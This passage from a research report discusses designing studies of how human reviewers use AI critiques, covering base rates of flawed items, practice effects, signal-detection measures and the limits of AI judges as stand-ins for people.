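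The datasets are also becoming outdated. In early 2025, the best models already matched or beat human experts on most of them, and current critics may have been trained on the answers. Researchers can still use the datasets to test people with critiques prepared in advance, but they need new items to test how well people work with a new critic.

### Realistic rates and practice

Filling the cells of the crossed design equally would make the critic unrealistic. Two of the three cells with critiques contain misleading ones, so only a third of critiques would be valid, and sensible reviewers would learn to ignore the critiques. Misleading critiques should be about as common in the study as they are with the real critic. Researchers can then get enough cases with misleading critiques by recruiting more reviewers rather than showing each reviewer more of them.

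The share of flawed items matters for similar reasons. In the medical set of *FindTheFlaws*, the clinicians judged the first 149 questions without knowing that the AI had got most of them wrong. Before the last 170, they learned that it had got only 20% right. The main clinician's agreement with the AI fell from 69% to 58%, while the other clinicians' stayed at 54%. A change of cutoff would produce this kind of fall, but the two batches contained different questions, so the news may not have caused it.

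A test in which half of the items are flawed measures d' most efficiently. If only 5% of real work is flawed, though, reviewers will probably use a different cutoff in practice. Running the whole study at 5% would take a lot of reviewers' time, because each would have to judge 400 items to see 20 flawed ones. A compromise is to run the main study with equal numbers of flawed and sound items and give a smaller group a realistic mix, mainly to estimate the criterion and the false alarm rate. Reviewers in both groups should know roughly how common flaws are in the items they judge.

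Practice can change reviewers' judgments in ways that look like an effect of critiques or hide one, so half of the reviewers should start with critiques and half without. No reviewer should judge the same item both with and without a critique, since they may remember it. Each item should appear with a critique for some reviewers and without one for others, so that differences in difficulty between items aren't mistaken for an effect of critiques. In research on the game *Go Viral!*, players had become better at telling true news from fake a week after playing, but so had people who had played Tetris. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the follow-up headlines were easier.

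Seeing critiques may also leave reviewers more suspicious when they later work alone, which would make their unaided judgments a poor baseline. A separate group that never sees critiques guards against this. The study should last long enough to compare early and late sessions, because Google DeepMind's fact-checkers no longer gained significantly from AI-selected quotes once they had more practice.

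### What AI judges can stand in for

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so many researchers now test critiques on AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. In one condition, the judge saw the solution and the stronger model's defence of it. In the other, a second model could also agree or disagree with the solution.

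Adding this critic helped in three of the five pairings. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. They had become better at telling the two apart, since stricter judgment alone would also have led them to reject more correct solutions. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of debate added nothing measurable.

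In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution less often after receiving a critique. Elasky and colleagues suggest confirming before any deployment that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge will verify the critic's claims. They treat this rule as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, but the same two checks would be worth making in a pilot study with people.

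AI judges can also help researchers prepare a human study. Running them on hundreds of items and critiques can show which items are too easy and whether supposedly empty critiques contain hints. If a developer plans to use AI raters in training, the AI judge is the reviewer of interest, not a stand-in for a human. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often such a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, measured against trusted labels. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) calculates d' and c for 14 AI judges. Its scale for c is the reverse of this report's, so judges that accept more readily have lower values.

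An AI judge's criterion is a poor guide to a person's, because it depends on how developers trained the model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training lowered their d' by an average of 0.34 when they judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Before the training, the models adjusted their answers too little in response to information about how common AI texts were, and afterwards most adjusted them too much. The training improved several models' answers on another task, judging whether negated statements were true.

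A model can be skilled at a task without behaving like the experts who do it. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided the same legal cases as a group of human judges and followed the law more strictly than they did, much as a group of students had.

An AI judge's consistency can also be misleading, because the judge may be missing changes that should affect its verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that AI judges are much better at ignoring irrelevant changes in a text than at noticing relevant ones. Running one model 10,000 times measures that model very precisely, but the sample is still one reviewer. These runs cannot show how much people differ, whether they tire of checking, or whether they stop reading critiques after a month.
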